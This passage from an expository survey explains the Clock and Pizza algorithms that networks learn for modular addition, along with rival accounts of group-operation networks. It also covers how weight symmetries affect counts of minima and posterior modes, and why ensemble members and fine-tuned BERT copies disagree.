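1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two positions. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
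3. Double the midpoint's angle, using absolute values.
4. Compare the result with each possible answer, as in the Clock.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The points closest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, which gives the procedure its name.

Doubling the angle relies on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). Turning the midpoint by 45° first gives the matching sine. Two ReLU units are enough to compute each absolute value. The logit is

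Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

It differs from the Clock's logit only in the first factor, which shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle.

### Adding 40 and 30 both ways

The table shows how both procedures add 40 and 30 on a circle of frequency 1, where the correct answer, 11, is at 67.1°. It assumes that the Pizza doubles angles exactly.

| | Clock | Pizza |
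|---|---|---|
| Position of 40 | (−0.437, −0.899) | (−0.437, −0.899) |
| Position of 30 | (−0.999, −0.053) | (−0.999, −0.053) |
| After combining them | (0.389, 0.921), at 67.1° | (−0.718, −0.476), at 213.6° |
| After doubling the angle | Not needed | (0.335, 0.794), at 67.1° |
| Logit for 11 | 1 | 0.862 |
| Logit for 10 or 12 | 0.994 | 0.857 |

The midpoint, at 213.6°, is on the far side of the circle, but doubling it gives 427.1°, which is one full turn plus 67.1°. With only the two absolute values per coordinate described above, the doubled angle comes out at 70.3°, and 12 scores slightly higher than the correct answer, 11. Trained networks use a better approximation. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail, 44 hidden units worked on a single circle.

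The numbers 50 and 20 also add up to 11, but they are almost opposite each other on this circle. The Clock's logit for 11 is still 1, while the Pizza's is only 0.027. On a circle of frequency 2, the same numbers are only 6.1° apart and the Pizza's logit is 0.999, so a network can use one circle to compensate for low logits from another.

The Clock also benefits from several circles, because a single one barely separates neighbouring answers. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Summed over these three circles, the Clock's logits are 3 for the correct answer and at most 1.94 for any wrong answer.

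### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention to one with ordinary attention. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either has the same effect on the logit. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other number. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for constant attention and 33.36% for ordinary attention. By the formulas, an exact Clock would average about zero, so the network with ordinary attention was not an exact Clock.

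The other measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It compares how much these logits vary among pairs with the same difference to how much they vary over all pairs. A low value means a − b explains most of the variation, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

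They also kept one circle of the embeddings and removed the rest. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of all the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula does fairly well because the two formulas differ by only one factor. This network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for certain values of a − b. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b.

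Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions to test what determines which algorithm a network learns. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks with circular embeddings switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock by these measures. Wider networks switched at a higher share of ordinary attention. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues also found a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that scored as a Pizza.

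The networks learned more than these two procedures. Circular embeddings appeared in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both procedures as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have one member in common.

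The theorem cannot split 59 in this way, because 59 is prime. But a circle can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on it, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. With the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the five highest-scoring answers to 40 + 30 on each circle are:

| Frequency | Five highest-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| 17 | 56, 4, **11**, 18, 25 |
| 3 | 30, 50, **11**, 31, 51 |
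| 44 | 3, 7, **11**, 15, 19 |

Only 11 is in all three sets. The network adds the logits rather than computing the overlap explicitly, and only the correct answer scores highly on every circle.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough at modulus 59 for a 90% chance that the correct logit leads every other by at least 0.5. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough for a lead of 0.9. They also counted frequencies in trained networks over a wide range of moduli and found logarithmic growth for both kinds of transformer. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that the two curves are nearly identical.

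They also looked at the total that each first-layer hidden unit computes before its non-linearity. In nearly all cases it was close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ_L) + cos(2πfb/n + φ_R),

where n is the modulus, f is the unit's frequency, and φ_L and φ_R are its phases, which set the values of a and b to which it responds most. They call such a unit simple. Replacing first-layer units with fitted simple ones usually left accuracy at 100%.

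Besides correct addition, the template predicts the shape of each unit's response and the number of frequencies. It does not specify how a network combines a and b on one circle, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this, writing that networks may compute the features by "very different pizza or clock circuits". Their result is compatible with one algorithm at the level of the template and two at the level below.

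### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the lower level. They claim that transformers with constant attention combine the inputs in the same way as those with ordinary attention, and that the Clock does not arise in practice.

Their theorem concerns all the first-layer units that share a frequency. Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles of a and b. If a unit is simple and its two phases are equal, its total is

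cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = (cos θ_a + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b)·sin φ.

Every such unit therefore combines the same two quantities, cos θ_a + cos θ_b and sin θ_a + sin θ_b. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc when plotted over all pairs of inputs.

If the two phases are independent, the units need the four quantities cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These keep a and b on separate circles, and the resulting surface is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that networks learn either the torus or a flattened version of it.

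The theorem assumes that every unit is simple, that its two phases follow the same distribution, and that the phases are not confined to a few fixed values. It treats every case other than equal phases as a torus, although phases that always differ by the same amount also give a disc. More importantly, a unit that responds to the Clock's angle sum is not simple. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock by assumption, and the case against the Clock depends on whether trained units are simple.

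The most direct evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the units of one frequency in each network and looked for the directions in which their totals varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together needed four directions, and its points formed a torus.

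They then trained 703 networks of each of four types: the two transformers, a fully connected network that adds the embeddings, and one that concatenates them. For each hidden unit, they recorded the pair (a, b) to which it responded most strongly. In both transformers and the network that adds embeddings, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the phases are equal.

They compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between the two transformers was about 0.02, both for the strongest response and for the centre of each unit's responses. An appendix gives 0.034 and 0.021 instead. The network with side-by-side embeddings was between 0.17 and 0.29 from the other three.

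### How far the challenge succeeds

The small distances do not show that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Both differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0084), although with samples of 20,000 points even slight differences could be. The distances also reflect only where units respond most, while Zhong and colleagues measured how the logits depend on the inputs.

In another appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-evaluate Zhong and colleagues' measures and find a much wider gap between the two transformers, with a distance of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They label the larger value a "very strong difference" in a table but call the distance small in the accompanying text. It is smaller than the distance from either transformer to the fully connected networks, which is between 0.97 and 1.35. The results for the two transformers also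 overlap, so neither measure reliably identifies which kind of attention a network has.

The disc is also hard to reconcile with an earlier finding by Zhong and colleagues, that the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention on a single circle does not collapse when a and b are almost opposite. The midpoint of such a pair is close to the centre of the disc, where it carries almost no information about the answer, so accuracy should collapse if the network used only the disc.

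Two features of the network might explain this. First, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with ordinary attention, which they describe as a weak non-linearity, some units also respond to the angle sum. A small angle-sum signal could matter most where the disc signal vanishes. Second, what attention adds to the residual stream can reach the output without passing through the hidden units, so an analysis of those units' totals does not cover it.

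Later work supports the Pizza more clearly than it settles the question of the Clock. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network without attention that adds its two inputs. To make the mathematics tractable, they analysed it with squaring in place of ReLU. Each unit's contribution then contains the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), the square of the Pizza's factor. When they replaced ReLU in the trained network with absolute value or squaring, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100%. With a linear function, it fell to about 4%, which is chance for their modulus of 23. These results would be expected if the network needs ReLU mainly to compute something like an absolute value.

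Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found units that are not simple. In fully connected ReLU networks without learned embeddings, the incoming weights followed nearly square waves instead of smooth cosines. A square wave also contains higher frequencies, so neither the disc nor the torus describes such a unit exactly. But replacing the weights with ideal cosines of the same frequencies and phases left accuracy above 99.9%, so the shape of the wave seems to matter little to how these networks add.

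Researchers have not settled on one account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both Zhong and colleagues, for the claim that several algorithms exist, and the work that unifies those algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard transformer as running the Clock. The evidence best supports a mixed picture in which networks with constant attention run the Pizza, while those with ordinary attention do much of the same computation and add a varying amount of multiplication. Neither side has tested both algorithms on both kinds of network with interchange interventions, which would be the most direct way to measure how much that multiplication contributes.

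### Same circuit, different frequency

Two networks that run the Pizza algorithm usually still differ in their frequencies. This difference comes from a symmetry of the task, not from a weight symmetry or a change of algorithm. If a + b = c modulo 59, then ka + kb = kc modulo 59 for any whole number k. When k is not a multiple of 59, multiplying by k only relabels the 59 numbers.

If a network has one circle of frequency 17, we can relabel its inputs and outputs with k = 7 to get a new network. The new network's embedding of a is the old network's embedding of 7a, and its logit for c is the old network's logit for 7c. It is still always right, but its circle now has frequency 1, because 17 × 7 leaves remainder 1 after division by 59. The weights between the embeddings and the output are unchanged, and every hidden unit does the same computation as before on relabelled numbers.

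No weight symmetry relates the two networks, because their logits differ. For 40 + 30, the wrong answers with the highest logits are 4 and 18 in the old network and 10 and 12 in the new one. The networks compute the same function only if we compare their final answers and ignore the rest of the logits.

This kind of difference can easily make a comparison misleading. Over all pairs of inputs, the totals of simple units with different frequencies are uncorrelated, unless the frequencies add up to 59. Activation matching will therefore find few good matches, even if the two circuits work identically. A researcher can correct for this by relabelling one network's inputs before comparing it with the other. McCracken and colleagues do something similar for single units. They rescale each unit to frequency 1, and units from transformers and fully connected networks then look alike.

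When networks use several frequencies, a single relabelling can rarely match one network's set to another's. Frequencies f and 59 − f count as one because they give the same circle in opposite directions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also treats them as one. There are therefore 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 possible sets of three. There are also 29 distinct relabellings, so any set can turn into at most 29 sets, including itself. If two networks chose three frequencies at random, the chance that some relabelling would match all three is 29 in 3,654, or 1 in 126. For example, relabelling with k = 7 turns the set 17, 3 and 44 into 1, 21 and 13, but no value of k turns it into 1, 2 and 3.

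One could relabel each circle separately, since the network adds up their logits. This shows that each circuit works in the same way, but whole networks still differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. By the Clock formula, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.94 out of 3 with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and 2.92 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. On Polger and Shapiro's test, the difference in frequencies is an individual difference, because it explains variation in performance among networks that do the task in the same way.

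The seed strongly influences which frequencies a network learns. He and colleagues show that the frequencies within each hidden unit compete during training. The winner tends to be the one that starts out largest, with its incoming and outgoing phases already close to aligned. Wang and colleagues derive a similar competition from the statistics of the training data, and find that the penalty on large weights removes units in which no frequency grows fast enough. In He and colleagues' network of 512 hidden units, each of the 11 distinct frequencies for modulus 23 survived in at least one unit, and two networks that both learn every frequency do not differ in which frequencies they use.

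### Rival accounts of other groups

Addition modulo 59 is one example of a group, a set with a reversible way to combine any two members. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), generalized the Clock to any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that the product of two members' matrices is the matrix for their combination. On their account, the network uses irreducible representations, which do not break down into smaller ones. It multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies by the inverse of the matrix for c, and uses the sum of the result's diagonal entries as the logit for c. This logit is greatest when c is the correct answer. For rotations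 of a circle, the logit is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks but described them differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They noticed that a typical unit's total takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, and its cosets are equal-sized blocks that together make up the whole. One subgroup of S₅ has 20 members and therefore six cosets. A network can use the left coset containing a and the right coset containing b to narrow the product from 120 reorderings to 20, and it can use other subgroups to narrow it further. To test this, they measured how much of a unit's variation remains within cosets. For over 99% of units, the variation was smaller within the cosets of some subgroup, and usually almost zero.

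This result does not rule out the other account. Any function on a group is a sum of matrix entries from irreducible representations, so one can always describe a unit that responds to cosets in those terms. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets, while *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) argues for irreducible representations.

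In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found a way to test the rival accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They reasoned that a good explanation of a network should let one prove that the network is accurate without trying every pair of inputs. Their own explanation combines the rival accounts. In it, the units use a finite set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange, and such a set corresponds to the cosets of a subgroup.

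For S₅, they used this explanation to prove that 45% of the networks they trained were at least 95% accurate. The proofs took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This suggests that both earlier explanations left out something important, though a failed proof does not show that an explanation is false. The other 55% of networks may work differently or may just need a tighter proof.

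## Counting solutions: minima, posterior modes and ensembles

Researchers can argue about how modular-addition networks work because they have studied the internal workings of many of them. For most tasks nobody has done this, and the claim that training finds many solutions rests on counting minima of the loss, peaks in a probability distribution over weights, or networks that make different predictions. Weight symmetries inflate the counts of minima and peaks, but they cannot change whether two networks' predictions differ.

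### Minima that multiply and merge

A minimum is a point in weight space where no small change lowers the loss. Reordering a layer's units gives another minimum where the network computes the same function, so a raw count includes one minimum for every order.

A ReLU network has infinitely many minima because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Each minimum therefore lies on a continuous surface of equally good weights, with one dimension per hidden unit.

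A penalty on large weights should make minima countable again, because it is lowest at one point on each surface. If a unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight −1, and the penalty ignores biases, rescaling by a factor c changes the unit's share of the penalty from 2 to c² + 1/c², which is lowest at c = 1. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that a whole network also has a single best set of factors, apart from degenerate cases. Writing each factor as e^u turns the penalty into a strictly convex function of the u's, which has only one lowest point. But when they trained small digit classifiers with such a penalty, no network reached its best scale. Each had infinitely many rescaled copies with a lower total loss, so none was strictly at a minimum.

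Spare units have the opposite effect and make permuted copies merge. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider a task that needs r hidden units, and assume that only one network of that size solves it perfectly, apart from reorderings. With exactly r units, the r! copies of this network are isolated points. With one more unit, paths of zero loss join them all. For example, one unit is enough to compute 3σ(2x), where σ is a smooth activation function. A network with a spare second unit can exchange the two units in three steps:

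| | First unit (weight in, weight out) | Second unit (weight in, weight out) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Move the spare unit's incoming weight | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| Transfer the outgoing weight | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Move the new spare unit's incoming weight | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The network computes 3σ(2x) at every point on the path, because changing the incoming weight of a unit with outgoing weight 0 does not affect the output, and while both units have incoming weight 2, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. But the path has two bends, and at the midpoint of the straight line from start to end, the network computes 3σ(3.5x). A connected set of minima therefore does not imply linear mode connectivity.

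If a task needs three units, a network with three units has six separate minima. A network with four units has a single connected set of minima, made up of 60 flat pieces. One could therefore report 6, 60 or 1 solutions, although by assumption only one set of three units does the task.

Şimşek and colleagues also trained 50 networks with ten hidden units on data generated by a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden units either copied one of the original four or contributed nothing, because its outgoing weight was zero or cancelled with those of identical units. Merging the copies and removing the useless units would leave the same four-unit network every time, so the 50 solutions differed only trivially. Ordinary image classifiers may not be so uniform, because here the data came from a network of the same kind and the researchers chose an activation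 function that rules out further symmetries.

Symmetry multiplies the points where training can get stuck, as well as the solutions. A stationary point of a network that is too narrow for the task reappears in wider networks as a family of points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. These families have far more flat pieces than the minima do when the task needs many units and the network has few to spare, but fewer when the network has many to spare. In experiments on a task that needs four units, networks with five often got stuck, while networks with 45 always reached a minimum. This fits the counts, but the number of pieces does not measure how much of weight space leads to each, so it cannot by itself predict where training will end.

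### Copies of every peak

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The prior, p(θ), gives the probabilities before any data arrive, and the likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how well the network with weights θ predicts the training data D. Together they give the posterior,

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D),

where p(D) makes the total equal 1. A mode is a peak of the posterior. To predict the output y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior.

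The likelihood depends only on a network's function, so reordering its units leaves the likelihood unchanged. The usual priors also treat every order alike, so each posterior mode has an equally high copy for every order of the units. With tanh units, sign flips add further copies. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) puts the total for one layer of 128 tanh units at about 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴.

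These copies make no difference to an exact prediction. Suppose that weight space divides into K regions, each a symmetric copy of a region S. Every region contributes the same amount to the average, so

p(y | x, D) = K ∫_S p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

and a single region contains everything that matters for prediction. Wiese and colleagues prove this for architectures with finitely many symmetries, which excludes ReLU networks. They recommend running several short Markov chains, random walks that visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than a single long one. It doesn't matter which copy of a mode a chain finds. If there were five functionally different modes and each chain were equally likely to find any of them, about 11 chains would on average be enough to find all five, however many copies each had. They report better predictions than a standard single chain gives.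 But the theorem does not show that the number of functionally different modes is small.

Copies can do harm when the posterior is only approximate, because the approximation may settle between them instead of on one. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often a separate bell curve for each weight. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, fitted one bell curve to an equal mixture of two, with each peak representing a copy. The fitted curve settled halfway between the peaks when they were less than about five standard deviations apart, and on one of them when they were farther apart.

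The network halfway between two permuted copies can perform very badly. The ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and its copy with swapped units lie about 3.2 apart, and the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every x. If each weight had a standard deviation of 1, a single bell curve would, by this rule, settle on that halfway network. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies would be about 32 standard deviations apart, and the curve would settle on one of them.

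Gelberg and colleagues prove that some copies lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer. A wide layer is likely to contain two similar units, and swapping them hardly changes the weights. But averaging two nearly identical units should do little harm, so averaging copies is presumably most harmful when they are a moderate distance apart. As a remedy, Gelberg and colleagues average the fitted distribution over every order of the units, which improved predictions in their experiments.

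Another remedy is to fix some weights so that no two units in a layer are interchangeable. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried this on a small energy-efficiency dataset. Fixing many weights at non-zero values reduced the prediction error from 0.115 to 0.076. Fixing a few at zero, which in theory removes the same symmetry, raised it slightly to 0.119. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' finding that fixed weights have to be large to have much effect. Fixing the larger number of weights at random reduced the error to 0.096, but random fixing probably makes many units distinguishable too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

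### How many peaks remain?

If permutation accounts for nearly all the barriers between trained networks, removing it might leave a posterior with a single peak. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, tested a version of this idea by matching whole distributions instead of single networks. Each run of variational inference gives a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. For one list of weights, with means m₀ and m₁ and standard deviations s₀ and s₁, they look for the permutation P that minimizes

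‖m₀ − Pm₁‖² + ‖s₀ − Ps₁‖².

The standard deviations help to distinguish weights that have the same mean but different uncertainty. After matching, Rossi and colleagues gradually moved the means and standard deviations from one distribution to the other and measured how well the intermediate distributions predicted. Mixing the two distributions, by drawing an increasing share of samples from the second, would have hidden any barrier because it doesn't test the weights in between.

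The measured barriers were close to zero for several architectures. This extends the evidence for a single basin from individual solutions to distributions. However, each distribution covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, so the experiment does not show what the rest of the posterior looks like.

Laurent and colleagues tried to look at the rest by training very large numbers of networks. They first trained 10,000 networks, each with two hidden units, to separate the same two clouds of points. A plot of the two outgoing weights showed each peak together with its mirror image, and sorting the units removed the duplicates.

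"Posterior" here means the distribution of networks that training produces from random starts, which can differ from the posterior in Bayes' formula. Permuted copies of a mode are equally high in this distribution because random initialization makes every order of the units equally likely, and permuting the units before SGD training just permutes the trained network in the same way.

They then trained 1,000 networks in each of three settings: a digit classifier with only 392 weights, and ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-100 and for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. They used these networks to judge several methods that approximate the posterior by sampling weights around a trained network. Dropout switches units off at random, a Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the curvature of the loss, and SWAG fits one to the weights reached during further training. They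 drew 100 samples from each method and measured the maximum mean discrepancy between the samples and the 1,000 networks, layer by layer, both with the raw weights and after rescaling every unit to length 1 and sorting the units. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

| Method | Around one network, raw | Around one network, symmetries removed | Around ten networks, raw | Around ten networks, symmetries removed |
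|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Laplace | 5.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| SWAG | 6.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Even after the symmetries are removed, samples around ten networks resemble the 1,000 trained networks more closely than samples around one do. So the neighbourhood of a single solution leaves out much of what training finds. Removing the symmetries also made every score in the table worse, apparently because the random order of the units in the raw weights had hidden differences that sorting exposed. In the digit experiment, however, removing them improved the Laplace score around ten networks from 1.8 to 0.8.

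These scores do not show that several peaks remain. A single broad peak would also extend well beyond the neighbourhood of one network, especially the neighbourhoods explored by dropout and Laplace, which varied only the last layer in the ResNet-18 experiments. The sorting is also fragile because it orders units by their largest weight. If two units have largest weights of 0.71 and 0.70, a tiny change can reverse their order. Two networks that matching would align well may therefore be sorted differently, and some of the remaining discrepancy may still be due to permutation.

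Laurent and colleagues also tried to count the modes directly with a standard clustering algorithm. The results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings and were unsatisfactory even for simple networks, so they have no estimate of how many modes remain after removing the symmetries.

### Why ensembles work

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, and it usually does better than its members. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of pictures and their errors are independent. At least two of them are then wrong on only 2.8% of pictures, so a majority vote is right on the other 97.2%. If the three are permuted copies of one network, they make the same mistakes and the vote is still wrong on 10%.

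Fort and colleagues explained the success of ensembles by showing that independent runs reach different functions. They compared independently trained networks with networks sampled around a single solution, by taking random steps, using dropout or fitting bell curves to the weights late in training. At similar accuracy, the independent networks disagreed more about which label to give. They also worked out how much two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated except for being right equally often. With accuracy a and C classes, the share of pictures that get different labels is

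2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1).

Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of inputs if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. The independently trained networks disagreed less than this, so their errors overlap more than chance would produce.

The gap was also large on unfamiliar inputs. When Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on pictures of house numbers, the divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random steps around one solution and 0.034 for the simplest bell curve.

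Laurent and colleagues looked for pairs among their 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks that had learned the same function. They compared each pair using mutual information, which measures how much more uncertain the average of two networks' predictions is than the individual predictions. It is zero if the networks always give the same probabilities. The score hardly varied from pair to pair, and they found no sign that any two networks had learned the same function. Among the digit classifiers with 392 weights, some pairs scored half the typical value, so very small networks seem to learn similar functions more often.

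No permutation or rescaling can explain this disagreement. Suppose that networks A and B give different outputs for an input x, and apply any weight symmetry φ to A and any weight symmetry ψ to B. Then

f_φ(A)(x) = f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x) = f_ψ(B)(x),

because a weight symmetry preserves the output for every input. If two networks disagree about 10% of a test set before matching, they disagree about exactly the same 10% afterwards.

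The argument is weaker for effective symmetries, because two networks related by such a symmetry may still disagree about unusual inputs. Differences that are trivial on ordinary pictures could therefore explain some of the divergence on house numbers, but not disagreement on ordinary test pictures.

### One basin, many functions

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) states that the members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins. This is true of the weights as trained and is compatible with the single-basin conjecture, which concerns the weights after matching. Networks in one basin can still disagree, because a basin is a region of low loss and networks with equal loss can make different predictions.

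The linear networks A and B, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), illustrate this. Like every network on the line between them, they are perfect on training data in which the two inputs are always equal. If an output above 0 means a positive label, we can test these networks on two new examples that should both be positive.

| Network | Output for (2, −1) | Output for (−1, 2) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
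| A | 2 | −1 | 1 of 2 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

A and B have the same training loss and test accuracy but disagree on both test inputs. The midpoint does better than either because, in a network this simple, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs.

In larger networks too, predictions must change somewhere along the line between two matched networks that disagree, even if the loss stays the same. Fort and colleagues observed such a change on a curved low-loss path between two unmatched image classifiers. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, while the predictions became less and less like those of the starting network.

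Some of the apparent conflict comes from the word "mode". Fort and colleagues use it to mean a distinct function, while in Bayesian statistics it means a peak in the posterior over weights. One function can have an enormous number of peaks, because every reordering of the units gives another. One broad peak can also contain many functions, as the line from A to B does. Laurent and colleagues infer from their disagreement scores that the posterior is far more complex than symmetries alone would make it. They may be right, but the scores do not show that it has more peaks.

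### Disagreement without a second algorithm

Two networks that make different predictions may run the same algorithm. Suppose one network computes the ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and labels x positive if the result is above 0.5. A second network does the same with both kinks moved 0.1 to the right. The two networks give different labels to every x between 0.5 and 0.6, and no weight symmetry relates them, but they carry out the same steps with slightly different constants. By Polger and Shapiro's test, this is an individual difference.

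The success of ensembles therefore does not show that their members use different algorithms. If five ramp networks run the same algorithm but have kinks that are off by small, independent amounts, averaging their outputs still reduces the typical error in the boundary by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Fort and colleagues found that two runs with the same seed, starting weights and batches gave slightly different predictions on a graphics processor, apparently because its arithmetic varied a little between runs. On Google's TPU chips, such runs always learned the same function. Small differences in the learned constants are a simpler explanation for the different predictions than a different algorithm, though variations in arithmetic could in principle lead training to one.

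Disagreement between networks is better evidence that they use different algorithms when it has a pattern. For instance, the errors of some BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI suggested that those models used a method that ignores word order. If two networks give different labels on 10% of a test set, with no known pattern, a researcher has a reason to look inside them, but the disagreement does not show whether they compute their answers differently.

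## Differences that remain: generalization, dynamics and features across seeds

If two networks give different outputs on a new kind of input, no weight symmetry can explain the difference. They may still differ only in their constants, like the two ramp networks whose kinks lie 0.1 apart. The text classifiers that seem to ignore word order are good candidates for networks that differ in more than their constants.

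### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

The copies behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI sentences. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would have agreed on only about 72%.

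They differed much more on HANS, the diagnostic set in which shared words are a misleading clue. In one category, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, but not as an unbroken run, and the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would score 50%. The table breaks this category down by construction, with an invented example of each.

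| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The baker called the pilot | The pilot called the baker | 0–66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The baker near the pilot called the nurses | The nurses called the pilot | 4–76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurses called the baker who the pilot knew | The baker called the pilot | 9–67% | 33% |
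| Conjunction | The nurses called the baker and the pilot | The baker called the pilot | 12–72% | 45% |
| Passive | The baker was called by the pilot | The baker called the pilot | 0–4% | 1% |

An effective symmetry could relate two of these copies on MNLI, where they mostly agree, but not on HANS. A more serious concern is that some copies have a general bias against answering "follows", which would raise their scores on these pairs even if they made no use of word order.

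The results on prepositional phrases show that the best copies don't ignore word order. When the second sentence did follow from the first ("The baker called the nurses"), every copy was right at least 98% of the time. A copy that also rejects 76% of the misleading pairs is telling the two kinds apart. A method that ignores word order couldn't do this with any choice of constants, because an unordered list of the first sentence's words doesn't show whether the baker or the pilot did the calling.

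But the worst copies may use word order too. Suppose a network computes

score = O + w·R,

where O is 1 if the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and R is 1 if the people have the same roles in both and −1 if their roles are reversed. The network answers "follows" when the score is above zero. For a swapped pair, w = 0.9 gives a score of 0.1 and the wrong answer, while w = 1.1 gives −0.1 and the right one. These two networks would get 0% and 100% of the swapped pairs right, although they take the same steps and differ in one constant. A network with w = 0 would also get 0%, and it really does ignore roles.

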